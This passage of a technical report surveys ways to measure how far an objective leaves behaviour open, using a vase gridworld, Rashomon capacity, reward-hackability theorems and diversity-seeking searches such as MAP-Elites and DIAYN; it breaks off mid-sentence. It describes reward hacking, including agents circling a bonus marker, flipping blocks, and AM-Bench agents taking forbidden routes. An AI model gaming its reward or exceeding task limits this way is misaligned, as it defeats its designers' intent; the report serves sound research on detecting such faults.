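# Measuring how underspecified an objective is by searching for different high-scoring policies

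## What it means for an objective to leave behaviour open

An objective is anything that scores a machine's behaviour, such as a reward function, a reward model learned from human ratings, a suite of software tests or a written specification. Objectives are nearly always incomplete because designers write down what they want done but leave out most of what they want left alone. Very different behaviours can therefore earn the same score. When those behaviours differ in ways the designer cares about, the objective is underspecified. One proposed way to measure underspecification is to search for many high-scoring solutions that differ from one another, and use their differences to estimate how much the objective leaves open.

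### Policies, scores and the high-scoring set

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment step by step and receives numerical rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, in each situation, or state, either one action or a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards discounted, and a policy's score is its average return over many runs. Training adjusts the policy to raise that score. The same terms can be extended to software, where the policy is a program or a patch and the score is its results on a test suite.

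The high-scoring set contains every policy in a stated class that scores at least a stated threshold. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, write it as the set of policies π in a class F for which V* − V(π) ≤ ε, where V(π) is the score of π, V* is the best score any policy can reach and ε is a tolerance. Whoever defines the set must choose F and ε, and enlarging either can only add policies. Statisticians call the corresponding set of prediction models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the term differently. They take it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, and reserve the term for policies that act identically but differ in their internal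 workings. This report is about policies that act differently.

### A vase on a three-by-three grid

In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and a designer cannot list every kind of vase in advance. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a small simulated room where the reward covers only reaching a purple door. In another of their environments, the stated reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

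In an even smaller version, simple enough to work through by hand, an agent starts in the top left square of a 3-by-3 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right square in four moves, the fewest possible, and nothing otherwise. A vase stands on the centre square and breaks if the agent steps there. The reward does not depend on whether the vase breaks.

Every shortest path consists of two moves right (R) and two moves down (D) in some order. There are 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 such paths, one for each way to choose which two of the four moves go right. The agent crosses the centre exactly when its first two moves differ. The last column below shows how often the agent takes each path if it flips a fair coin whenever both moves are available.

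| Path | Vase | Probability with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| RRDD | intact | 1/4 |
| DDRR | intact | 1/4 |
| RDRD | broken | 1/8 |
| RDDR | broken | 1/8 |
| DRRD | broken | 1/8 |
| DRDR | broken | 1/8 |

Four of the six paths break the vase, but the coin-flipping agent breaks it with probability 1/2. Each edge path is more likely than each path through the centre, because an agent that reaches a corner has no choices left, while an agent in the centre still has one flip to make.

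The number of distinct behaviours that score well depends on what counts as distinct. Four squares offer a choice between right and down, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic rules that use only those moves. Many of these rules differ only on squares the agent never visits, so they produce only six paths, and the six paths produce two outcomes for the vase. Six is the natural count, but sixteen and two are also defensible, and turning such counts into a proper measure takes further work.

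All six paths earn a reward of 1, so measuring how bad the worst of these behaviours is requires a second scale. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in its side-effects task. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, but a separate performance function also deducts 5 points if a box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. In the vase example, whoever wrote the objective would have to choose the size of the penalty.

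How likely training is to produce a bad policy depends on the training procedure as much as on the objective. A learner that settles ties by coin flip breaks the vase with probability 1/2, and one that chooses uniformly among the six paths breaks it with probability 2/3. A learner that always settles ties by going right takes RRDD and never touches the vase, while one that alternates its moves breaks it every time.

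These quantities need not even rise and fall together. On a 5-by-5 grid with the vase again in the centre, the count given by Shihab and colleagues is 70 shortest paths. Of these, 36 cross the centre (six ways in times six ways out), and the coin-flipping agent breaks the vase with probability 3/8. The number of high-scoring behaviours has risen more than elevenfold and the chance of damage has fallen, while the worst case is still a broken vase. A large high-scoring set is therefore poor evidence of a large risk.

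### Harmless and harmful freedom

The paths RRDD and DDRR are different behaviours, but it does not matter which one the agent takes. Most objectives leave many harmless choices like this open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, and that the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

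Designers often want an objective to leave behaviour open. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare two surprising solutions. One is Move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo startled human experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. The other comes from a block-stacking task in which the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of placing it on the blue one. They put both solutions on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. This makes underspecification harder to measure, because a search can return different solutions, but a person or some further criterion has to decide which of the differences are objectionable.

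Harmful freedom is easy to produce in current AI agents. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and ran them with five language models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. They scored task completion separately from compliance with the task's restrictions. When the instructions included the restrictions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the instructions but still scored compliance with them, completion was 77.5% and compliance 4.7%, and agents never achieved both in the same run. The researchers estimate that compliance would have reached only 9.4% even if every agent that asked the user a question had received full information.

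The benchmark includes tools that reach protected information or act outside the task's limits, so a forbidden route was always available, and 4.7% should not be taken as a rate for ordinary office work. The agents also weren't disobeying, since nobody had told them the rule. But as in the vase example, the part of the objective that remained visible, task completion, barely distinguishes conduct its author would accept from conduct its author would not.

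### Underspecified and misspecified objectives

In the vase example, the intended behaviour ties for the highest score. An objective is misspecified when it ranks an unwanted behaviour above the intended one. This would happen if the designer added a small bonus for stepping on the centre square, perhaps to encourage progress towards the goal, because the four paths that break the vase would then score higher than the two that spare it. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the objective. An exploit is a particular solution that does this.

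The bonus also shows that a measurement based on spread can miss a fault in the objective. With the bonus, only four paths reach the top score, down from six. A search confined to that score would return several different routes, but all of them break the vase, so it would find no disagreement about the vase. The objective is worse than before, yet by this measure it is less underspecified. Lowering the threshold by the size of the bonus brings back the edge paths and the disagreement, so whether the fault shows up as spread depends on the threshold.

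D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between structural failures and failures from underspecification in predictors, which are models that label inputs and take no actions. Their example of a structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was informative in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use it. In an underspecified case, a sound model would score just as well, but the training process has no way to select it. Retraining should distinguish the two, because structural failures should recur in every copy of the model while failures from underspecification should vary between copies.

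Omitting part of the true objective from a reward can leave policies tied or rank them in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stated reward and the true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Take a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that leaves out only the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward for the attic alone does reverse it, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these results at 1 and 2.

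The hackability test compares every pair of policies in the class, so it is stricter than the definition of misspecification used here, and its result can depend on which policies are in the class. The original vase reward gives all six shortest paths the same score, so it is not hackable there. But if the class also includes a policy that stands still, and the owner prefers no delivery to a broken vase, the reward wrongly ranks the vase-breaking paths above standing still. It is then hackable, even though the intended route still ties for the top score.

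Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that a system can learn an undesired goal even when the specification is correct, if that goal performs well in training and badly in new situations. They call this goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes it to underspecification, and attributes specification gaming to incorrect specifications. The two accounts are compatible if "correct" means that the objective scores the training situations as its author would wish, because such an objective can still leave open what the system should do in situations that training never covered.

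### The proposal and what would count as success

The idea of measuring this freedom by search draws on several lines of work. Research on underspecification identified the problem that equally good scores can hide consequential differences. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Work on specification gaming raised the concern about exploits and catalogued real cases. The use of disagreement as a signal comes from ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same job. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models that perform alike on familiar data can give very different rewards to the outputs of the policy they are meant to guide.

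The closest earlier work is probably *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a method for learning from ambiguous data. Its running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier based on the animal and one based on the background would both label every photograph correctly. The method first trains a set of functions that fit the data but differ from one another, then chooses among them using a little extra information, such as the label for one photograph of a cow in a desert. The proposal examined here is to keep the first stage and study how the functions differ.

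The investigator picks a class of policies, a minimum score and a behaviour descriptor, which is the set of features the search uses to decide whether two policies count as different. A diversity-seeking search then looks for policies that meet the minimum score and differ from those already found, and stores them in an archive. The investigator uses the spread of the archive to measure how underspecified the objective is, and inspects the archived policies for exploits.

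The measurement should agree with the true answer wherever the problem is small enough to enumerate. It should also fall when the author tightens the objective, as when adding "do not enter the centre square" to the grid task cuts the number of paths from six to two. It should not vary much with the search algorithm or the running time, because a measurement that did would reflect the search more than the objective.

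To succeed as an alarm, which is harder, the search would have to turn up exploits that the author had not thought of, and finding none would have to give some reason to believe that few exist. Neither result would show how likely ordinary training is to go wrong, because a search rewarded for finding unusual policies will reach some that ordinary training almost never would. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that a reward being hackable under their definition is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

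The result in the grid depends heavily on the descriptor. If the descriptor records only whether the first move goes right or down, the archive has two cells, which RRDD and DDRR can fill. Coverage is then complete, but the search has found no path that breaks the vase. This happens one time in four if the search generates paths by flipping coins and keeps the first path for each cell. A descriptor that recorded the state of the vase would prevent the error, but only someone who had already thought of the vase would include it.

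## How to put a number on the high-scoring set

The vase grid has six shortest paths. Counting policies doesn't work once the agent can choose its moves at random, because it can go right with probability 0.5, 0.51 or any other value, so even a small grid has infinitely many policies. To measure the size of the high-scoring set, an investigator needs a description of behaviour under which some policies are close together and others are far apart.

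### Describing a policy by what it does

The usual description is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Shihab and colleagues write it as

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1, so each entry is a share of the agent's discounted time. In a task with a fixed number of moves and no discounting, an entry is simply a share of the moves. A four-move path on the vase grid has four entries of 1/4 and zeros everywhere else. Squares that the agent never reaches contribute nothing, so the sixteen rules in that example have only six occupancy measures between them.

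A policy's score is then a weighted sum, V(π) = Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the reward for each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all its policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. A reward function sets a direction across the solid. The optimal policies lie on the corner, edge or face farthest in that direction, and the high-scoring set is the slice at that end where V* − V(π) ≤ ε.

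### Covering the set with balls

Shihab and colleagues measure the size of this slice by asking how many balls it takes to cover it. Their distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancy measures. It is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with no overlap. A ball of radius ρ contains everything within distance ρ of its centre. The occupancy Rashomon capacity of a policy class F at tolerance ε is

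log₂ N(D_ε, 1/H),

where D_ε is the set of occupancy measures of the high-scoring policies in F, and N is the smallest number of balls of radius 1/H that cover it. H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that carry weight. The logarithm gives the answer in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of balls. The name comes from Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, who introduced a measure of that name for classifiers.

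Their worked example is a 6-by-6 grid in which the agent earns reward only at the corner opposite its start. A shortest path has ten moves, five of them to the right, so there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 shortest paths. If each path counts separately, the size of the set is log₂ 252 = 7.98 bits.

Other choices of distance and radius give other answers. Each move carries a weight of 1/10, so the distance between two paths is a tenth of the number of moves they do not share. The closest pairs differ at a single square, where one path goes right then down and the other goes down then right. This changes two moves, so the distance is 0.2. A ball of radius 0.1 centred on a path therefore contains no other path, and covering the set with such balls takes 252 of them. The definition also allows centres that are not paths. An agent that flips a coin between two neighbouring paths is at distance 0.1 from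 both, so a ball centred on its occupancy measure covers the pair. The 252 paths can all be paired this way, and no ball of that radius covers three, so the smallest cover has 126 balls.

| What counts as different | Classes or balls | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every path | 252 | 7.98 |
| Balls of radius 0.1, centred anywhere | 126 | 6.98 |
| The square reached after five moves | 6 | 2.58 |
| Balls of radius 0.9, centred on paths | 2 | 1.00 |
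| Balls of radius 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The two balls in the fourth row are centred on the two edge routes, since every path shares its first move with one of them. All five rows describe the same objective, environment and 252 paths. A capacity in bits means little unless the distance and radius are reported with it, and comparing two objectives makes sense only if the same distance and radius are used for both.

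At a radius of 1/H, the capacity can miss brief unsafe actions, because no single step carries more than 1 − γ = 1/H of the total weight. Suppose a delivery robot opens a private letter once per run and then carries on exactly as it would have otherwise. Its distance from a robot that leaves the letter alone is at most 1/H, so one ball covers both policies and the capacity can be zero even though only one of them opens the letter. Breaking a vase has a larger effect on the distance if the state description records the damage, because every later step then takes place in a different state and the distance builds up.

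### A penalty for leaving a trusted path

Given one example of acceptable behaviour, a natural way to shrink the set is to penalise departures from it. Shihab and colleagues subtract λ times the distance from a reference policy π₀, so the new score is V(π) − λ TV(d^π, d^π₀). The reference must be optimal. Its penalty is zero, so it scores V*, which no other policy can exceed even before its penalty. Any policy whose new score is within α of V* must therefore satisfy λ TV ≤ α, which puts it within distance α/λ of the reference. When λ is at least αH, all of these policies fit in one ball of radius 1/H and the capacity is zero.

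They checked this on the 6-by-6 grid by listing all 252 paths. They set α = 0.01 and used the path that goes five moves right and then five down as the reference.

| Penalty λ | Paths left | Bits | Distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 7.98 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 252 | 7.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

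The halving depends partly on the choice of reference path. A path along the edge has one neighbour at distance 0.2, because it has only one corner to cut. A staircase path that alternates right and down has nine such neighbours, so with a staircase as the reference, a penalty of 0.05 leaves ten paths instead of two.

The theorem assumes that someone already has an optimal policy they trust, so the usefulness of the result depends on whether that trust is justified. If the reference path ran through the vase, the same penalty would concentrate the set around policies that break it, and the capacity would still fall to zero. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that large problems would need a reliable way to estimate the distance. They also explain why the more familiar entropy penalty, which acts on how random a policy is, does not have the same effect. Two deterministic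 policies with equal scores have the same entropy, so the penalty leaves them tied.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the optimal reference with a base policy that only has to be a sensible starting point, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They assume that the stated and intended rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. They penalise the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of a policy and the base policy, which grows steeply when the policy often does things the base policy rarely does. Under those assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how much intended value a policy gains over the base policy.

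In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the stated reward was average speed and the intended one was short commutes. Training on speed alone taught the automated cars to block the on-ramps, and the intended score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Training with the occupancy penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 that came from training on the intended reward itself. In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty improved the score only from −12.26 under the base policy to −10.24, while training on the intended reward reached −2.65, so staying near the base policy gave up most of the available improvement. The penalty scores in both simulators are also somewhat optimistic, because for each type of penalty the researchers reported the strength that did best on the intended reward, which a designer normally could not observe.

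A reference penalty is an awkward way to measure underspecification. It shrinks the high-scoring set by adding information to the objective, so a low capacity afterwards reflects both the objective and the reference. The penalty strength needed to reach a given capacity is perhaps more useful, as a rough indication of how much the original objective left out.

### What the differences cost and how likely they are

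Capacity doesn't measure how much the differences between policies matter. 7.98 bits of freedom among routes may be harmless, while a set of two policies has only one bit even if one of them is disastrous. For a safety question, a more direct measure is the spread of intended value, which is the gap between the best and worst policies in the high-scoring set as the person who wrote the objective would judge them.

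Capacity and spread are related. Two policies in the same ball of radius 1/H are at most 2/H apart. If the intended reward for any one step lies within a range of width B, their discounted intended returns can differ by at most 2B. A set that fits in one ball therefore has a bounded spread, although the bound is not reassuring when that range includes a catastrophe. The spread does not bound the capacity in turn, because a set with a large capacity can have a spread of zero.

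Unlike a count, spread can depend heavily on a single policy. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general bound on the loss from choosing whatever scores best on an imperfect objective. The bound is small only if no option is greatly overrated, and one large overestimate can be enough to cause a large loss. A search that samples 99% of the high-scoring set may estimate its size well and still miss the policy that determines the spread.

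Computing the spread also requires the intended reward, which the objective's author failed to write down. In a test environment, the experimenter can supply it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a distance that can then be computed between the written reward and the intended one. They first remove differences that cannot affect how a reward ranks policies, such as a bonus for entering a state that the agent loses again on leaving, and then rescale both rewards to a standard size before comparing them. They prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can follow from optimising one reward in place of the other. On one version of the scale, described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), 0 means that the rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, 1 means nearly the opposite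 order, and almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart. The distance compares rewards over every policy, good and bad, so it complements a measurement of the high-scoring set but cannot replace it.

Without the intended reward, an investigator has to assume something about it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take every reward that has correlation r with the stated one on the reference policy's behaviour, and find the worst of them for a given policy. If g is the policy's average stated reward, in standard deviations above the reference, its guaranteed gain in intended value is

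r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

measured in standard deviations of the intended reward. Take g = 1 and a divergence χ² of 4. With r = 0.9 the guaranteed gain is 0.9 − 0.436 × 1.732, or about +0.14. With r = 0.8 it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.732, or about −0.24. A modest change in an assumption that is hard to check turns a guaranteed improvement into a possible loss.

The formula applies only to policies that stay within states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits. Liu and colleagues point out that elsewhere the correlation imposes no constraint and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. A search that rewards novelty will tend to find policies that go there, so the worst-case spread over everything it finds may well be infinite unless the author adds another kind of limit.

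Expected loss also depends on the probability that training lands in each part of the set. If training ends in part i with probability pᵢ and the intended value lost there is Lᵢ, the expected loss is Σ pᵢLᵢ. Capacity depends on neither pᵢ nor Lᵢ, and spread depends only on the extreme values of Lᵢ. Karwowski and colleagues give some idea of how far the possible losses can differ from those that training produces. They drew random environments and random pairs of true and proxy rewards, blended each pair to get proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking in all five of their environments when they trained without a penalty, but they had chosen environments whose rewards were known to be hackable. Neither figure is a base rate for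 rewards that people write in practice.

### When two rewards can never conflict

An author might hope to skip the measuring and prove that an objective leaves no harmful room. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with their test for hackable rewards. In symbols, two rewards with scores J₁ and J₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

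A stated reward and an intended reward form an unhackable pair if raising the stated score can never lower the intended one. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies must be equivalent there if the set has volume. A set has volume if it contains some policy together with every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. Geometrically, each reward is a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. A set with volume contains policies that differ by such a step, which makes the pair hackable.

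In the earlier cleaning robot example, a reward that left out only the kitchen never reversed the owner's ranking of policies, as long as the robot either cleaned a room or did not. Letting the robot act at random is enough to reverse it. One policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen. It scores 2 on the stated reward and is worth 2 to the owner. Another always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It scores 1.9 but is worth 2.9 to the owner. The stated reward therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the owner prefers the second.

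Both of these policies score close to the maximum of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when the set contains only policies within ε of the best score, for any ε above zero, so restricting the search to high-scoring policies cannot remove the conflict.

Skalse and colleagues also stated that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancies, and any reward, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the original claim fails because any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either in the same order as the first reward, which makes it equivalent, or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable.

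If an objective has anything missing from it, "no harmful room" cannot be true once the class includes random policies, unless the omission makes no difference to the ranking or the stated reward is trivial. An author can instead defend a claim about size, for instance that every policy scoring at least 10 is worth at most 2 less than the intended one. An author can also claim that a particular list of policies contains no conflict, but that may stop being true if another policy is added. Finding one reversed pair adds very little, since the theorem already guarantees that such pairs exist. It is more useful to know how large the reversal is and how easily training would reach it. Skalse and colleagues suggest extending the definition to account for both, by ignoring reversals smaller than some amount of true value and by weighting reversals by the chance of meeting those policies during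 optimisation.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the original condition too restrictive. They instead call a reward hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower intended value than the base policy. This tests whether optimisation would leave the designer worse off than keeping the base policy, which is closer to the practical worry, but the result depends on how good the base policy is.

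An unhackable objective can also be underspecified. A reward of zero everywhere is unhackable with respect to every other reward because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues set this case aside as trivial, but it is the extreme case of underspecification because every policy ties for the top score. A test for whether an objective leaves room for harmful policies therefore has to cover ties as well as policies ranked in the wrong order.

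If the search runs in a simulator, the simulator can be another source of conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching result for two models of how an environment responds to actions. Unless the models rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally, they order some pair of policies oppositely, and this again holds among high scorers. An archive may therefore contain policies that exploit the simulator even if the reward is sound. A graded version of the definition helps by counting only disagreements larger than a chosen amount under both models. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models' next-state probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total variation, and the effective horizon is at most 11 steps, then the two models cannot order any two policies oppositely by more than 1 unit of return under both.

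### Where to set the threshold

All of these measurements depend on how we choose ε, which defines the high-scoring set, and a natural choice can hide the worst faults. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, and its designer added a small bonus for passing a marker on the route without noticing that the robot can circle the marker and collect the bonus repeatedly.

| Policy | Stated score | Value to the designer |
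|---|---|---|
| Circle the marker clockwise | 40 | 0 |
| Circle it anticlockwise | 39.5 | 0 |
| Deliver by the north route | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver by the south route | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver, with some damage | 9 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 39, one point below the maximum, admits only the two circling policies. They are nearly identical and equally worthless to the designer, so the count is low and the spread of intended value is zero. Both measures make the objective look tightly specified, although it is badly wrong. Including policies that randomize barely changes this. A robot that circles in 29 of 30 runs and delivers in the other scores 39 on average and is worth about 0.33 to the designer, which raises the spread only to about 0.33.

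A percentage tolerance does no better unless it is very large. A 15% tolerance sets the threshold at 34, and the deliveries enter the set only when the tolerance reaches 75%, which lowers the threshold to 10. The set then contains both kinds of behaviour, and the spread jumps to 10, which makes the fault obvious.

A threshold tied to the maximum also makes the result depend on how hard someone searches. A weak search that misses circling would find a best score of 10, set the threshold at 9, and return three policies that all deliver the parcel. A stronger search would find the score of 40, raise the threshold to 39, and exclude those three. The two sets could be similar in size but have no policy in common. With a fixed threshold of 9, further searching can only add to the set.

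The remedy is to base the threshold on the behaviour the designer wants. If the designer can demonstrate one acceptable delivery, its score of 10 becomes the threshold, which means ε = V* − V(π_intended) = 30. For classifiers, where the smallest achievable loss is also unknown, Hsu and Calmon similarly suggest setting the tolerance relative to a reference model. The threshold should be slightly below the demonstrated score to allow for noise. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets its tolerance at the error rate where the confidence intervals of two classifiers stop overlapping. If the robot's returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 and each policy gets 100 runs, each average has a standard error of 0.2. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.28, so a gap of less than about half a point is not good evidence that one policy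 scores below another.

The demonstrated score is useful on its own. If a competent delivery scores 10, a policy that scores 40 deserves inspection whatever the rest of the set looks like. It may be an exploit, or it may be a better way to do the job, especially if the demonstration was clumsy. This comparison can't flag exploits when a correct solution already gets the maximum score. If the score is the share of software tests passed, for example, a correct program scores 100% and an exploit can only tie with it. A threshold at the maximum then admits both, and it is difficult to tell them apart.

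If no single threshold is convincing, the investigator can vary it and report the size of the set at each value. For prediction models, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) plots the size of the set against the tolerance and chooses 15% as a stable midpoint. Finding a range where the size is stable helps address the concern that it depends on an arbitrary cut-off. That concern is fair, since *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that sets of near-equivalent classifiers grew rapidly even at tolerances of 0.02 or less. But stability can be misleading when the reward is flawed. As the threshold for the delivery robot falls from 39.5 to just above 10, the set stays at two policies, both of them exploits. Choosing a threshold from this flattest part of the curve would therefore give a set in which no policy makes deliveries.

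A plot of the sweep is more informative if it shows the best and worst intended value at each threshold as well as the size of the set, and marks the score of the demonstrated behaviour. For the delivery robot, the best value stays at 0 until the threshold reaches 10 and then jumps to 10, while the worst stays at 0 throughout. This pattern indicates that the objective ranks the wrong behaviour first. If the best value is high from the start and the worst is low, good and bad behaviour tie near the top, as in the original vase grid. Drawing either curve requires a search that has found the policies and someone to judge them.

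## Algorithms that search for different high-scoring policies

One can list every shortest path on a small grid, but larger tasks need a search. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it tends to find only one way of doing the task. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, used a standard algorithm to train six policies to cross a square arena, and nearly all of their runs followed a straight line to the goal. A diversity-seeking search rewards the learner for taking other routes. The main algorithms differ in how they define a difference between policies and how they keep the score high while searching for different ones.

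### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that does not use the score. It starts with a population of random policies, runs each one and records its outcome under the chosen behaviour descriptor, such as where a robot ends up. A policy's novelty is the average distance between its outcome and the k nearest outcomes in an archive of earlier ones. The algorithm copies the more novel policies with small random changes and keeps the most novel of the old and new policies as the next population. It also adds some new outcomes to the archive, so that similar ones stop counting as novel.

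Novelty search ignores the score because a score can mislead a search. In a maze, for example, rewarding a robot for getting closer to the exit can lead it into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than a search guided by the objective in maze navigation and two-legged walking. But novelty search has no minimum score, so an investigator who wants only high-scoring policies has to discard everything below the threshold afterwards, which may be most of the archive.

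The results also depend on how the policies are built. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021) showed in *Selection-Expansion* that novelty search explores efficiently when small changes to a policy's parameters cause small changes in its outcome. When small changes can cause large ones, which they describe as the usual case, performance depends strongly on the rules for discarding policies. Two investigators could therefore get archives of different sizes from the same objective.

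MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced, brings the score back in. Its user picks a few features of behaviour and divides each into ranges, which makes a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random policies, run them, and place each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of the policy in it.
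3. Run the copy and record its score and features.
4. If the copy's own cell is empty, or holds a policy with a lower score, put the copy there and discard the old occupant.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The output is a map in which each cell holds the best policy found for one combination of features. A cell belongs to the high-scoring set if its policy reaches the threshold, and one such policy proves that the objective permits that kind of behaviour. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may be empty either because no policy has those features or because the search failed to find one. Ruling out the second explanation requires some guarantee about the search's coverage.

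Many policies can share a cell, and MAP-Elites keeps only one of them. If an exploit scores higher than honest work in the same cell, the archive keeps the exploit. But on a test suite, an exploit can only tie with honest work. In the standard version, a new policy must score strictly higher to replace the stored one, so the archive keeps whichever of the two it found first. A finer grid might separate them, but the number of cells grows quickly. With ten ranges per feature, three features make 1,000 cells and ten features make 10 billion.

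Some related algorithms have no grid and store any policy that is far enough from those already in the archive. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used this family of methods to find faults in a single trained policy. It kept the policy fixed, varied the starting conditions, and searched for low rewards instead of high ones. This found a wider variety of failures than a dedicated testing tool did, with no larger test budget. Measuring how underspecified an objective is requires varying the policy instead.

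### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, avoided choosing a distance by hand. Their method, DIAYN, trains one network to perform a fixed number of skills, each of which is a policy with its own label z. At the start of every run the algorithm draws a label at random, and the agent follows that skill to the end. A classifier looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the label. In place of a task reward, the agent earns

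log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With five equally likely skills, the agent earns 0 when the classifier has no idea which skill it is watching and log 5, or about 1.61, when the classifier is certain.

The classifier and the skills train together. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly, which pushes the skills apart because a skill that moves randomly near another is easily confused with it. Without a task reward, a simulated running robot learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over.

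Making skills more different stops increasing the reward once the classifier can identify them with certainty, and a slight difference in posture may be enough for that. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that skills a classifier can distinguish need not differ in any meaningful way, and they rely on the randomness bonus to spread the skills out.

Repeated runs of DIAYN may also disagree. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) proved in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* that DIAYN's objective is a convex function of a skill's occupancy measure. When maximising a convex function, the maximum a search reaches can depend on where it starts, so the set of skills it finds may be less diverse than the best possible set. They concede that the different maxima may be almost equally good, and Eysenbach and colleagues saw little variation between random seeds.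 Anyone using the method for measurement should still repeat it from several starting points.

Kumar and colleagues combined DIAYN's reward with a task in what they call structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or SMERL. They first train a standard agent and treat its highest return, R*, as the best possible. They then train the skills on the reward

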